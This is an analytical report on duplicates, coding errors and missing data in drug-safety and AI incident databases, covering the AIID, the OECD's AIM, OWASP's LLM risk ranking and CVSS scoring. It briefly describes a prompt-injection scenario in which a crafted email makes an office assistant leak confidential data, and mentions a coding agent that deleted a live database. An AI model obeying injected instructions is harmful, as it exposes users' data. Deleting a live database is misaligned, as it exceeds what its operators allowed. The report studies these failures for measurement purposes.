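EU law requires companies and national regulators to work together to detect duplicates (EMA, 2017). In 2015 the agency also took over part of the literature search. Companies remain responsible for most substances, while the agency covers some that many companies sell, according to EMA's *Medical literature monitoring*. The service began with a trial of 50 active substances in July 2015 and soon grew to 300 chemical and 100 herbal ones, according to FDAnews' *EMA's Medical Literature Monitoring Service Kicks Into Full Operation*. It enters each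 case in EudraVigilance once, so companies don't have to enter it themselves.

The Pharmaceutical Journal reported at the launch that EMA expected the service to reduce duplicates. This is plausible because the service removes a direct cause of them, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect. Centrally entered cases still need checking for duplicates. EMA's *Process description for managing duplicates* covers situations in which such a case repeats one already in the database, or in which another organisation obtains new information about it.

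Any benefit may also be limited to Europe. EMA passes the cases to the companies so that they can meet their reporting duties elsewhere, and several companies may then send the same case to the FDA. The FDA's 12 reviews date from 2020, five years after the service began, and a third of the duplicates in them still came from published articles.

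## Duplicates and the unit of counting in AI databases

A drug safety team can check whether two similar reports describe the same patient. Editors of AI databases often lack such a simple test, and must decide how much one record should cover before they can call another a duplicate.

### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

In the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, a report is evidence and an incident is the database's own account of an event. A second article about the same event therefore usually adds a report but not a new incident.

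By 2022 many submissions in the editors' queue described a danger but no actual harm. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed filing these separately as issues, which are much like the OECD's hazards. One example is a story about slightly altered street signs that fool image-recognition software, which was an issue because nobody had exploited the weakness. McGregor and colleagues also proposed the variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

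The same paper gives an example in which these definitions determine whether a set of reports adds one incident to the total or none. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Its editors were waiting for a known misidentification before opening an incident. They would then attach all the earlier reports to it and classify every further mistake by the same system as a variant. They could instead have opened an incident from the start by treating the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

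A variant is a new event, so it isn't a duplicate. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category because editors can't process every failure of a system that makes thousands of similar mistakes. A drug database, by contrast, gives each patient with the same reaction a separate record, because the repetition is itself a warning. If the AIID files a hundred repeats as variants, an analyst who counts only incidents can't tell a fault that occurred once from one that occurs every day.

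### Cases that are hard to divide

The AIID records the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Paeth and colleagues found hard to divide, as a single incident, number 101. In any statistics, a scandal that brought down a government and sent many children into foster care therefore counts as much as one accident in a warehouse. If the AIID instead kept a record for each family, the scandal's thousands of records would far outnumber those of most other harms in the database.

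Car crashes cause a different problem, because separate incidents can look alike. The AIID has several records of crashes and near misses involving the same car models. Editors can keep these apart when the reports describe distinct failures, such as a car braking suddenly in a tunnel or mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. Many reports give no such details, and some cover a series of crashes. One AIID record concerns a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. If one of those accidents also has its own record, an analyst who adds up deaths across the database could count its deaths twice.

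Disinformation campaigns can last for years and change over time. The AIID has one record for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors open a record for one piece of disinformation when there is enough reporting on it, and otherwise record the wider campaign. Journalists complicate this by combining separate events into one larger story. A program that can label two records only as "same" or "different" cannot correctly label a pair in which one describes a campaign and the other an episode within it.

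### Composite reports in a search for chatbot harm

A composite report covers many events, or a general pattern, under one heading. Mengesha and colleagues found how much such reports can distort a count when they searched AIM and the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users.

| | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 |
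|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | 8 | 77 | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated count of harms | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

The harm estimates for AIM cover only the individual cases, while those for the AIID cover every matching record.

Matching records in AIM rose almost tenfold, but after the team removed duplicates and composite reports, the number of cases rose only from one to three. Most of the matches described actual self-harm, a lawsuit over it, or chatbots' general tendency to respond badly to people in distress.

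AIM's way of grouping articles helps explain the duplicates. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news-monitoring service Event Registry supplies articles it has grouped by event. AIM processes these groups in a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that related articles published further apart may become separate incidents. A death, a lawsuit some months later and a settlement the following year could therefore appear as three incidents. The OECD also seems to have changed its approach between the two years, since its *Event Registry data* describes a method that applied before November 2024. Part of the rise from 8 to 77 could come from that change.

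Even the cleaned figures are not a full count. AIM can't be downloaded in bulk, so the team combined exports of up to 100 results each, filtered by country, type of system and type of harm. For 2025, the AIID search returned far fewer matches than the AIM search but twice as many individual cases.

The 12 AIID records for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite reports. The composite reports concerned a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the Character.AI platform, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The team's program gave each record a range for the number of harms it described. The OpenAI statement and the assessment of chatbot characters accounted for almost the whole rise, from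 2 harms in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025.

Deleting every composite report would create a different error by discarding evidence of scale. OpenAI's statement can't be matched to individual people, but it gives a better idea of the scale of the problem than six separate cases do. Mengesha and colleagues use company figures to estimate that there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations of this kind in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. A database could keep composite reports and mark them, so that analysts can leave them out when counting cases and still use them when estimating scale.

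Sorting the reports by hand would take a lot of work, because general discussion of AI risks is more common in the news than accounts of particular incidents. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,000 randomly chosen news reports about AI. They found 193 about a specific harmful event and 407 that discussed risks without enough detail to identify one. The team's language-model program picked out the event reports with a precision of 90% and a recall of 76%. It therefore keeps most general discussion out of the incident count but misses about a quarter of the reports on real events.

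### The same incident in several databases

Combining databases adds further duplicates. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to AI failures, using one news article for each of 9,705 entries (1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM). They state that they did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one database, so the number of distinct incidents must be lower than 9,705.

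How much this overlap matters depends on how the data are used. The team added several types of response, such as lawsuits and denials, to an existing classification. The new types made up 37% of the labels in both the AIID and AIAAIC, and 42% in AIM. Each figure covers one database, so overlap between databases doesn't distort it. But the figures may agree partly because the databases contain some of the same incidents, which makes their agreement less impressive.

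In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) linked the same three databases and counted 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 appeared only in AIM. They collected their data separately and removed AIM events that involved no actual harm, so their total isn't a correction of the 9,705.

They began by joining records that shared an AIID number or the address of an article. They then used a program to find records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model to identify which of these described the same incident. They merged two records that human curators had entered separately only if the model matched them in at least two of three runs. They also instructed the model to keep records apart when unsure, which was a sensible precaution given the false matches in VigiBase.

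The 45-day limit probably misses some matches. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date listed in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, so two databases could easily date the same event several months apart. Shared article addresses will identify some of these pairs. The accuracy of the linking is unknown, because the five robustness checks in the paper's appendix test other parts of the work.

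McGregor and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in 2022, a numbering system that several databases could share. Each number would identify the database that issued it, then the incident, then the variant, so AIID:101.3 would be the third variant of the AIID's incident 101. Other databases could cite that number when they covered the same event.

### Shared numbers for car crashes and software flaws

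US crash data already work roughly this way. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. If one company built the driving system and another operated the car, both may report the same crash, and either may later update its report. In NHTSA's public files, each report and each version has a number. Reports that appear to describe the same crash share a "Same Incident ID", so an analyst can count crashes instead of rows.

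Crashes are easier to link than most AI incidents because each has a place, a date and at least one vehicle with an identification number. NHTSA's method is a useful model, but the agency doesn't seem to have published an error rate for its links.

Software flaws often have several identifiers. The same flaw in an open-source package may have a CVE number, a second identifier in GitHub's database of security advisories, and a third in a list maintained by a programming language's community. OSV, a database that Google started to bring such lists together, records these identifiers as aliases. If A is an alias of B and B of C, OSV treats A and C as aliases too. It has a separate field for flaws that are related but distinct. Anyone combining the lists should count each group of aliases as one flaw.

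The CVE programme also had to decide what counts as one flaw. Broadly, it gives two flaws separate numbers if developers could fix one without fixing the other. If a single flaw receives two numbers by mistake, the programme rejects one of the numbers. The rule for separating flaws works for ordinary code, which a developer can inspect and repair line by line. It is harder to apply to a language model, because retraining may change many behaviours at once and nobody can say in advance which harmful answers share a cause.

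Aliases don't remove duplicates from every collection of vulnerability data. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined four datasets that researchers use to train programs to find flaws in code. Between 17% and 99% of the items were duplicates, depending on the dataset. These were repeated pieces of code, so the figures don't measure duplication in the CVE list or in AI incident databases. A program will look more accurate than it is if the same item appears in both its training and test data.

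### Linking methods tested on AI incident reports

Researchers have compared two methods for linking reports to incidents against the decisions of AI database editors. One ranks known incidents by their similarity to a new report, and the other groups reports into incidents from scratch. Both rely largely on the reports' text, since few AI reports have the coded fields that the hit-miss model needs.

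Reports of the same incident can differ in their details. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. In the AIID's record of the incident, one article's headline gives 54 workers treated and another's gives 24 sent to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues quote a passage from the same record that mentions 30 more workers treated at the scene, so both figures are probably right. One article also blames a "robot" and the other an "automated machine". A program that required the number of injured people to match would have recorded this as two incidents.

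In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking method on 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program compares a report's meaning with each incident's, much as the FDA's researchers compared drug narratives, and ranks the incidents by similarity. The team tested several models on 475 reports kept out of training.

| Method | Right incident among the top three |
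|---|---|
| Word matching | 58% |
| Word matching with extra machine-written search terms | 70% |
| Best model of meaning, report title only | 77% |
| Best model of meaning, title and full description | 98.2% |

Finding duplicates among real submissions is harder than this test. All 475 reports belonged to incidents already on the list, so the program never had to recognise a new incident. Many real submissions describe new incidents, and for each of those the program would still offer its three closest matches, even though none would be correct.

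The study's ranking scores imply that the program's first choice was right for about 95% of the test reports. If the database automatically accepted that choice for 100 reports, half of them about new incidents, it would file about 47 of the 50 reports on known incidents correctly. It would also attach all 50 reports on new incidents to old ones, so only about 47% of its links would be correct. An editor who sees the program's three suggestions and can reject them all would avoid most of these errors, which makes the program more useful as a search tool than as an automatic filter.

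Two other features of the test may make the program look better than it is. Russo and colleagues did not report separate results for incidents that closely resemble each other, such as crashes of the same car model, where wrong matches are most likely. They also split the data into training and test sets by report, not by incident. The average incident had almost five reports, so the program had probably trained on other reports about many of the incidents in the test.

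To see how the program would cope as the database grew, the researchers also sorted the training reports by date and trained it on larger and larger portions, from 571 reports to 2,855. The share of test reports with the right incident in the top three rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, although it dipped to 88.3% in between. Only the training reports were in date order, and the test reports stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well the program would handle future submissions. With 2,855 training reports, the program scored three percentage points lower than in the main test, which used about the same number, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

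The AI Incident Database (AIID) has built a similar tool. The AIID's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* explains that the tool represents each incident by the average of its reports. The developers noticed a possible bias connected with incidents that have few reports. This could be a serious weakness, because most new incidents begin with only one or two.

Zhang and colleagues tried the harder task of sorting reports into incidents without a ready-made list of incidents. Their program finds the reports most similar to each report, estimates whether each pair describes the same incident, and then groups the reports. They tested it against groupings made by AIID and AIAAIC editors. Of the pairs the program linked, 51% belonged together, and it found 82% of the pairs it should have linked.

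Its overall accuracy of 96.3% means very little, because a program that never linked any reports would have scored 96.2%. However, the test was harder and more realistic than the FDA's comparison of random pairs, because the team chose the non-duplicate pairs from reports that looked most alike.

Because so many links are wrong, the rule for forming groups matters a great deal. In an early experiment, the team grouped all reports connected by any chain of links, which produced a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, nearly as many as the 264,776 in the final collection. OSV can safely follow chains of aliases because people have stated that the two numbers in each link refer to the same flaw. A program's guesses are much less reliable, and one wrong guess can join two large groups.

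Zhang and colleagues then required every report in a group to match every other, the rule the Uppsala Monitoring Centre also uses. The groups now overlapped well with the editors' groups, with an average score of 0.895 out of 1. But the program split some incidents across multiple groups, producing 476 groups for the editors' 351 incidents, or 36% too many.

The full RiskNet collection has 54,386 groups. If the program splits incidents at the same rate as in the test, these groups represent about 40,000 incidents. The true error could be quite different, because the test used reports from the AIID and AIAAIC, while about two-thirds of the full collection is Chinese-language news.

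## Coding errors and disagreement between classifiers

Once someone has linked the reports of the same event, a coder assigns the event to fixed categories. Every later count by type of harm depends on these assignments.

Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "I lie awake until three." The nurse writes "trouble falling asleep", and a coder at the drug company looks for the nearest entry in the dictionary. *Fatigue* would be wrong, but *Insomnia* and *Initial insomnia* would both be defensible. If the dictionary had no entry for sleep problems, the coder would have to choose a poor match or leave the complaint out. Training and checking reduce wrong codes, but two coders can still disagree when the scheme allows either answer. Adding a missing category requires revising the scheme.

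### One reaction under several names

The MedDRA dictionary has five levels. The lowest contains synonyms and alternative spellings, each linked to one preferred term. Preferred terms belong to two levels of broader groups and then to 27 organ classes. In an example from *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*, the preferred term *Hepatitis B* belongs to *Hepatic viral infections*, then to *Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders*, and then to *Hepatobiliary disorders*. A term can belong to more than one organ class, so an illness can be classified as both a liver disease and an infection.

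Analysts mostly count preferred terms, and version 24.0 of MedDRA had over 24,000 of them, according to *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*. That much detail can hide a common reaction. In *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (2025), Proestel, Popat and colleagues at the FDA give the example of insomnia. If one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", the patients are coded under different preferred terms, and a table that counts each term separately understates how many people slept badly.

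Invented figures show the effect. Imagine a trial with 200 people on a drug and 200 on a placebo.

| Preferred term | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| *Insomnia* | 5 | 2 |
| *Initial insomnia* | 4 | 1 |
| *Middle insomnia* | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 12 | 4 |

A reviewer could dismiss any one of the first three rows as chance. The total is a threefold difference that deserves a closer look.

Counting reports at MedDRA's broader levels doesn't always give a suitable total for a medical problem. The terms for abdominal pain fall into at least two groups, one of which also contains *Hiccups* and *Breath odour*. *Lethargy*, *Listless* and *Fatigue* belong to three different organ classes. Safety reviewers therefore use grouped queries, which are lists of preferred terms chosen because they describe the same medical problem. More than 80 FDA reviewers helped build 104 such lists for drug trials. Each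 has a narrow version, containing terms that make the condition very likely, and a broad version, which adds terms that only suggest it. For example, the narrow list for depression includes *Major depression*, and the broad one adds *Crying* and *Apathy*.

Building a list also involves judgments about cause. The Standardised MedDRA Queries, an older set of groupings, omit *Alcoholic pancreatitis* from their acute pancreatitis list because a drug presumably didn't cause it. The FDA's list includes it. Proestel and colleagues point out that an investigator may blame alcohol too quickly when a patient has a history of drinking, and that someone with a damaged pancreas may be especially sensitive to a harmful drug.

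To test the lists, the team used 459 late-stage trials of drugs whose labels already warned of a given reaction. A list passed if the reaction was more common among people on the drug than in the comparison group. The pass rate was 93% for the narrow lists and 94% for the broad ones. The test was easy to pass, since a list with no value would pass about half the time. The team did not compare the lists with single preferred terms, so the results show that grouped queries detect known reactions, but not how many of those reactions single terms would have missed.

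### How often drug coders err

Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched the medical literature and found only one study that compared two coders' work. Both coders were experienced but new to MedDRA. They independently coded 260 descriptions of adverse events from a trial and chose different preferred terms for 32 (12%). They disagreed on only about 5% of descriptions at higher levels of the hierarchy, so many of the mismatched terms were at least closely related.

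A medical committee then judged whether the codes were right. It rejected 8% of the codes even for descriptions that the coders had found easy. In a larger set of 1,640 events, the error rate was around 10%.

*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information to the Medical Dictionary* reported a better figure. An expert approved the codes for 3,140 of 3,234 items (97%) that patients had described in their own words. But the expert was judging codes that someone had already assigned, and it is easier to accept a reasonable code than to choose the same one unaided. The total also excludes 95 items that the reviewers could not assess, such as "hose hurts my ears", which a coder had filed as *Skin irritation*. If all 95 were wrong, the share of correct codes would fall to 94%.

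Updating the coding dictionary can also change a record's codes, even if nobody edits the record. When researchers moved 436 terms from one version of MedDRA to a later one, 38 (9%) got a different preferred term, a different organ class or both. A trend that spans such an update may partly reflect the new dictionary.

Some of the most serious problems come from coders following the rules. Under the MedDRA manual that Schroll and colleagues examined, a coder who reads "cut her own wrist" should enter a self-inflicted laceration, unless the report clearly states that the patient meant to die. The rule stops coders from guessing at motives, but it also makes suicide attempts harder to find. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, coders recorded some suicidal tendencies as "emotional lability" and others as aggression or worsening depression. The trial's original publication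 called the drug generally well tolerated. The pattern emerged only after the FDA and independent experts re-examined the cases.

### Deaths filed as something else

Reports to MAUDE, the FDA's medical device database, include a much simpler code for the type of event, which the submitter records as death, injury, malfunction or other. FDA rules require the submitter to choose death if the device may have contributed to a death or if the cause of death is unknown. The choice matters because death is the only category that FDA staff routinely review in full.

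*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) looked for deaths in reports filed under categories other than death. The team searched the free text of reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The search flagged 290,141 reports, and submitters had classed 151,145 of them as deaths. The team then read a random sample of 1,000 of the rest, as well as selected reports for 62 phrases linked to death.

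They estimated that 23% of the flagged reports in other categories described a patient who had died, which comes to about 31,552 reports. MedTech Dive led its coverage with the 23%, a figure that readers could easily mistake for the share of deaths that submitters misfiled. That share is smaller:

31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) ≈ 17%

The death category had a recall of about 83%, assuming that every report filed under death belonged there. An earlier study, summarised in CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events*, found similar shares of misfiled deaths for two heart devices, 17.5% for the Sapien 3 replacement valve and 24.7% for the MitraClip.

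Not all of these reports broke the rules. If a patient's device failed and the patient later died of something clearly unrelated, the submitter could properly call the event a malfunction. But the search could not find deaths that submitters described in words outside its list. The method takes little enough work to use routinely, because a reviewer would find one death in roughly every four or five flagged reports.

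Submitters have far more room to disagree when they describe what went wrong with the device. They choose from 487 problem codes, and the FDA instructs them to pick the most detailed one that fits, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Submitters put about one death in six under the wrong event type when they had only four types to choose from, so they are unlikely to choose very consistently among 487 codes.

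### Agreement on AI incidents

The AIID hosts several classification schemes. The scheme from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, covers harm. Its annotators record whether an identifiable person or thing suffered harm, and whether that harm can be linked directly to an AI system's behaviour. They also separate tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. The GMF taxonomy (Goals, Methods and Failures) covers causes. Its annotators record what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. News articles often give enough detail about the system's purpose and technology, but very little about the fault.

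Researchers have measured agreement on some other schemes. Popchanovska and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They sorted responses to AI failures into 32 types, such as lawsuits, investigations and denials. Two people labelled the same 300 records, assigning up to five types to each, without seeing each other's labels or those of the language model that had classified the whole collection. The team selected the 300 so that rare types would appear often enough to test, so they were not a simple random sample.

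The two annotators had a pooled kappa of 0.76 across all 32 types, which suggests good agreement, but they gave identical sets of labels to only 81 of the 300 records (27%). Both results are possible because each record required 32 yes-or-no decisions. The annotators differed on 486 of the 9,600 decisions (about 5%), and those differences were spread over most of the records. The labels are probably good enough for a chart of common responses, but someone who wants every record with a particular combination of responses will miss many.

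For one type, measures against conflicts of interest, kappa was only 0.17. Rare categories are prone to low kappa. Suppose two people each apply a label to 10 of 300 records, but only 2 of those records are the same. They still agree on 284 records, or 95%, because neither applied the label to 282 of them. Chance alone would give 93.6% agreement, so kappa is 0.17. A database could therefore have excellent overall agreement and still be useless for studying its rarest harms.

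The study also contains an example where two different codings of the same fine are defensible. Under the taxonomy's written rules, a regulator's fine counts as a legal action, while the financial category covers private compensation and settlements. But a table of worked examples gives both labels to a $10 million fine from a data protection authority. Neither the annotators nor the model received the written rules with their instructions, so the test can't show whether the rules would have helped.

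Mengesha and colleagues tested a narrower task, deciding whether AIID records matched a precisely worded question. They used two questions, one about injuries involving self-driving vehicles, with three human raters, and one about chatbots and self-harm, with four. Their program first sorted the records into matches, partial matches and non-matches. The raters then judged a shuffled sample without seeing the program's classifications.

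| Average kappa | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles, overall match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Right kind of vehicle | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots, overall match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Right kind of conversation | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right kind of harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model agreed with people on the overall decision more than they agreed with one another, but it did less well on the component judgments. For self-driving vehicles, it was much worse than the human raters at recognising the relevant harm, which the overall figure does not show. None of these averages is precise, because there were so few raters. In one pairing on the chatbot question, the model and a person agreed perfectly, and the researchers suspect that the person may have seen the model's answers. The researchers tested only one model and ran it only once.

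### Why agreement is not accuracy

Coders can agree perfectly while all making the same mistake. If every coder in the paroxetine trial had filed suicidal tendencies under "emotional lability", kappa would have been 1, but the safety table would have been just as misleading.

Classifiers that work from the same material also share its errors. In the study of incident responses, the annotators and the model labelled short statements that a language model had already extracted from news articles, not the articles themselves, so they could not label anything the extraction had missed. Popchanovska and colleagues had a different language model check 375 of those statements against the articles, and it judged 87% to be faithful. Most of the others had dropped a qualification or an attribution, so a company's claim to have done something might appear as fact. Two annotators who read the same overstated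 sentence will probably give it the same label.

High agreement between a model and people shows that the model can replace another person following the same instructions. Checking whether the labels are right requires comparing them with better evidence, such as the full article, a court file or an expert's diagnosis. Low agreement is easier to interpret, because when two people give incompatible labels, either at least one is wrong or the definition is unclear.

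### The OWASP measurements

The largest test so far of label accuracy in AI records comes from software security. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a Top 10 list of security risks for applications built on large language models, based mainly on practitioners' opinions. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two leaders of that project, Lambros and Wilson, compared the ranking with recorded incidents.

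The project collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC, a catalogue of AI controversies. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each read a record's description and chose one of 20 risk categories or "out of scope", and their votes decided the label. To measure recall, one of the project's authors reviewed 1,200 records, labelling each from its text alone before seeing the models' votes and making a final decision. Those decisions and 323 further checks of individual labels were used to calculate the precision of each category.

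| Category | Precision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% | |
| Supply chain | 93% | |
| Safety bypass through images, video or audio | 44% | A deepfake may also count as misinformation or deliberate abuse |
| Fine-tuning that undermines safety training | 33% | A single check, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 78% |
| Exposure of hidden instructions | 31% | Attackers often expose instructions in order to override them |
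| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 13% | Easily confused with poisoned training data |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of text. Only about one in eight records with that last label concerned a flaw in embeddings, so anyone counting the label would mostly have counted records about other things.

If a database knows its precision and recall, it can correct a count. Multiplying the number of labels by precision gives the number of correct labels. Dividing by recall then adds the cases that the classifier filed elsewhere:

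corrected count = labelled count × precision / recall

Take two invented categories, with precision values from the two ends of the OWASP range.

| | Labelled count | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 200 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 52 |
| Category B | 100 | 0.93 | 0.8 | 116 |

By raw labels A is twice as common as B, but after correction B is more than twice as common as A.

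Lambros and Wilson explain their correction inconsistently. They state in one passage that categories with low precision receive large upward corrections, but also explain that low precision means most of the labels don't belong. Low precision lowers a corrected count and low recall raises it, so a count goes up only when recall is lower than precision. Their statistical model is more elaborate than this arithmetic because it also carries the uncertainty in each measurement through to the final ranking.

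Where measurements were missing, the researchers had to assume values, and these can affect the results more than the data do. All 323 label checks were of vulnerability records, so for the AIAAIC records they assumed an average precision of 50%, and for 16 of the 20 categories they assumed a recall of around 1%. They describe the recall figure as conservative, but under the simple formula it would turn 10 labelled incidents into about 500.

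The analysis also gives two accounts of the "out of scope" label that can't both be true of the same labels. In one, the three models assign it to 2,394 records. In the other, the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never uses it and puts every record into one of the 20 categories, even though about 38% of the reviewer's 1,200 records belonged in none of them. If the second account is right, the classifier lacked a category that many records needed, and measuring recall for the other 20 would not reveal this.

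The category for deliberate abuse of language models received 863 labels, which Lambros and Wilson attribute to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But only 342 records in the whole collection came from AIAAIC, so at least 521 of the 863 must be software vulnerability records. Those seldom concern deepfakes, so misfiling seems a likelier explanation for many of them.

The reviewer's own labels are also open to doubt. From the text alone, the reviewer disagreed with the models on about 900 of the 1,200 records (75%). In the final decisions, they disagreed on 553. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer in at least roughly 350 cases after seeing it. Without a second reviewer, nobody can tell whether the models' answers revealed something the reviewer had overlooked or the reviewer was swayed because three models agreed.

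On this reference set, the classifier's ranking of categories from most to least common was close to the reviewer's, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). The ranking can therefore be roughly right even when individual labels are poor. However, on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, the method reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

The experts' ranking of the most important risks barely matched the ranking based on incident data. Kappa was 0.20, with an uncertainty range of −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. For instance, prompt injection ranked first in the expert vote but twelfth in the incident data, with plausible ranks from 4 to 18. The official list gives the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, which seems about the most that such data can justify.

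### Severity scores and weakness types

Vulnerability records carry two further codes that depend on judgment. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a scorer's choices about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. Changing one choice can shift the score a good deal.

A crafted email might make an office assistant leak confidential data the next time its user asks a routine question. Scorers might all agree that the attack works over a network, is easy, needs no login and exposes everything the assistant can read. They could still disagree on whether the user's question counts as taking part in the attack, and on whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Under version 3.1 of the scoring formula, both judgments affect the score.

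| Does the user take part? | Does the damage spread? | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 6.5 | Medium |
| No | No | 7.5 | High |
| No | Yes | 8.6 | High |

A company that repairs only high-severity flaws at once would postpone this one under the first reading.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent answers on particular scoring choices, even for very common kinds of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. Differences in training or employer can't explain why people disagree with their own earlier answers. The study could measure consistency but not accuracy, because there is no independently correct score to compare the ratings with.

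The other code names the type of weakness, using a public list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). One such weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Until the list added a specific entry for it (CWE-1427) in late 2024, analysts had to use the general code for injection (CWE-74) or the one for command injection (CWE-77). A chart of CWE-1427 alone would therefore make prompt injection appear to begin in 2024. As with insomnia, the solution is to search for the whole family of codes.

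### What improves coding, and by how much

In AI incident data, the best evidence is for clearer definitions. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the AIID incidents that happened at work. Two researchers independently labelled 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.79, and then resolved their disagreements. The model's first labels agreed with the resolved labels at a kappa of 0.66. After the team examined the model's errors and added criteria to its instructions to prevent them, kappa rose to 0.85.

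Part of that gain may not carry over to other records, because the team tested the new instructions on the same 100 incidents that had revealed the errors. Even so, the procedure takes little work. Any database could label a small set of records twice, find where the labels differ, rewrite the definition, and then test it on different records.

Double coding, in which two people label each record and a third settles their differences, finds errors that a single coder would miss. In the MedDRA study it would have sent 32 of 260 events to the third person. It can't catch cases where both coders make the same error. Coders could save work by referring only the cases they feel unsure about, but the 8% error rate on events that coders had thought easy suggests that this would miss errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much double coding improves an AI incident database. A small team of volunteer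 editors probably can't code every record twice, but double coding a regular random sample would at least help them estimate the error rate.

The GMF taxonomy lets annotators record uncertainty by marking a label as known or potential. For the coding agent that deleted a live database, an annotator could record a language model as the known technology and list faulty permissions only as a potential cause. An analyst can count only the known labels for a cautious total, or include the potential ones for a generous total. The FDA's narrow and broad lists serve the same purpose, and the FDA tested them on hundreds of trials. No comparable test of the GMF labels seems to exist, so we can't say how often a potential cause turns out to be the real one.

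Storing the reason for a label, ideally with the sentence that supports it, helps other people find mistakes, though it doesn't make the label more accurate by itself. GMF annotators can attach supporting passages. Lambros and Wilson published the classifier's rationales, and for the 1,200 reviewed records they published the reviewer's first label, the models' vote and the final decision separately. Readers can therefore see how often the reviewer moved towards the models, which they couldn't learn from the final decisions alone. But the published records lack the original CVE or AIAAIC numbers, so a reader who doubts a label can't easily look up the source.

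A reference set can be used to correct category counts without fixing any individual record. In the OWASP analysis, the original classifier put too many records into a few crowded categories, while a combination of newer models did not. After correction, the two estimated each category's share with about the same accuracy.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample of labels checked. If the precision of 0.13 for category A came from checking 30 labels and finding 4 correct, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. With recall fixed at 0.5, the corrected count would be between 21 and 119, and the upper end is higher than category B's 116. Thirty checks are enough to show that the raw count of 200 is much too high, but not quite enough to establish which category is larger.

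## Missing, late and outdated information

Even if a database holds exactly one record for the woman with jaundice, filed under the right term, that record may lack the details needed to judge whether the antibiotic harmed her. Without the date she started the drug, a reader can't tell whether her skin turned yellow before the first tablet. If the dose is missing, the reader can't check whether she took too much. The record also needs the outcome, because recovery after she stopped taking the drug would make it a likelier cause.

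### Scoring a drug report for completeness

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre measures these gaps in VigiBase with a score called vigiGrade (Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, 2013). Every report starts with a score of 1 and loses a percentage for each missing item. Three of the centre's medically trained experts agreed on the penalties, which are largest where missing information makes it hardest to judge whether the drug caused the reaction.

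| Missing item | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Time from start of treatment to reaction | 50% |
| Reason for treatment | 30% |
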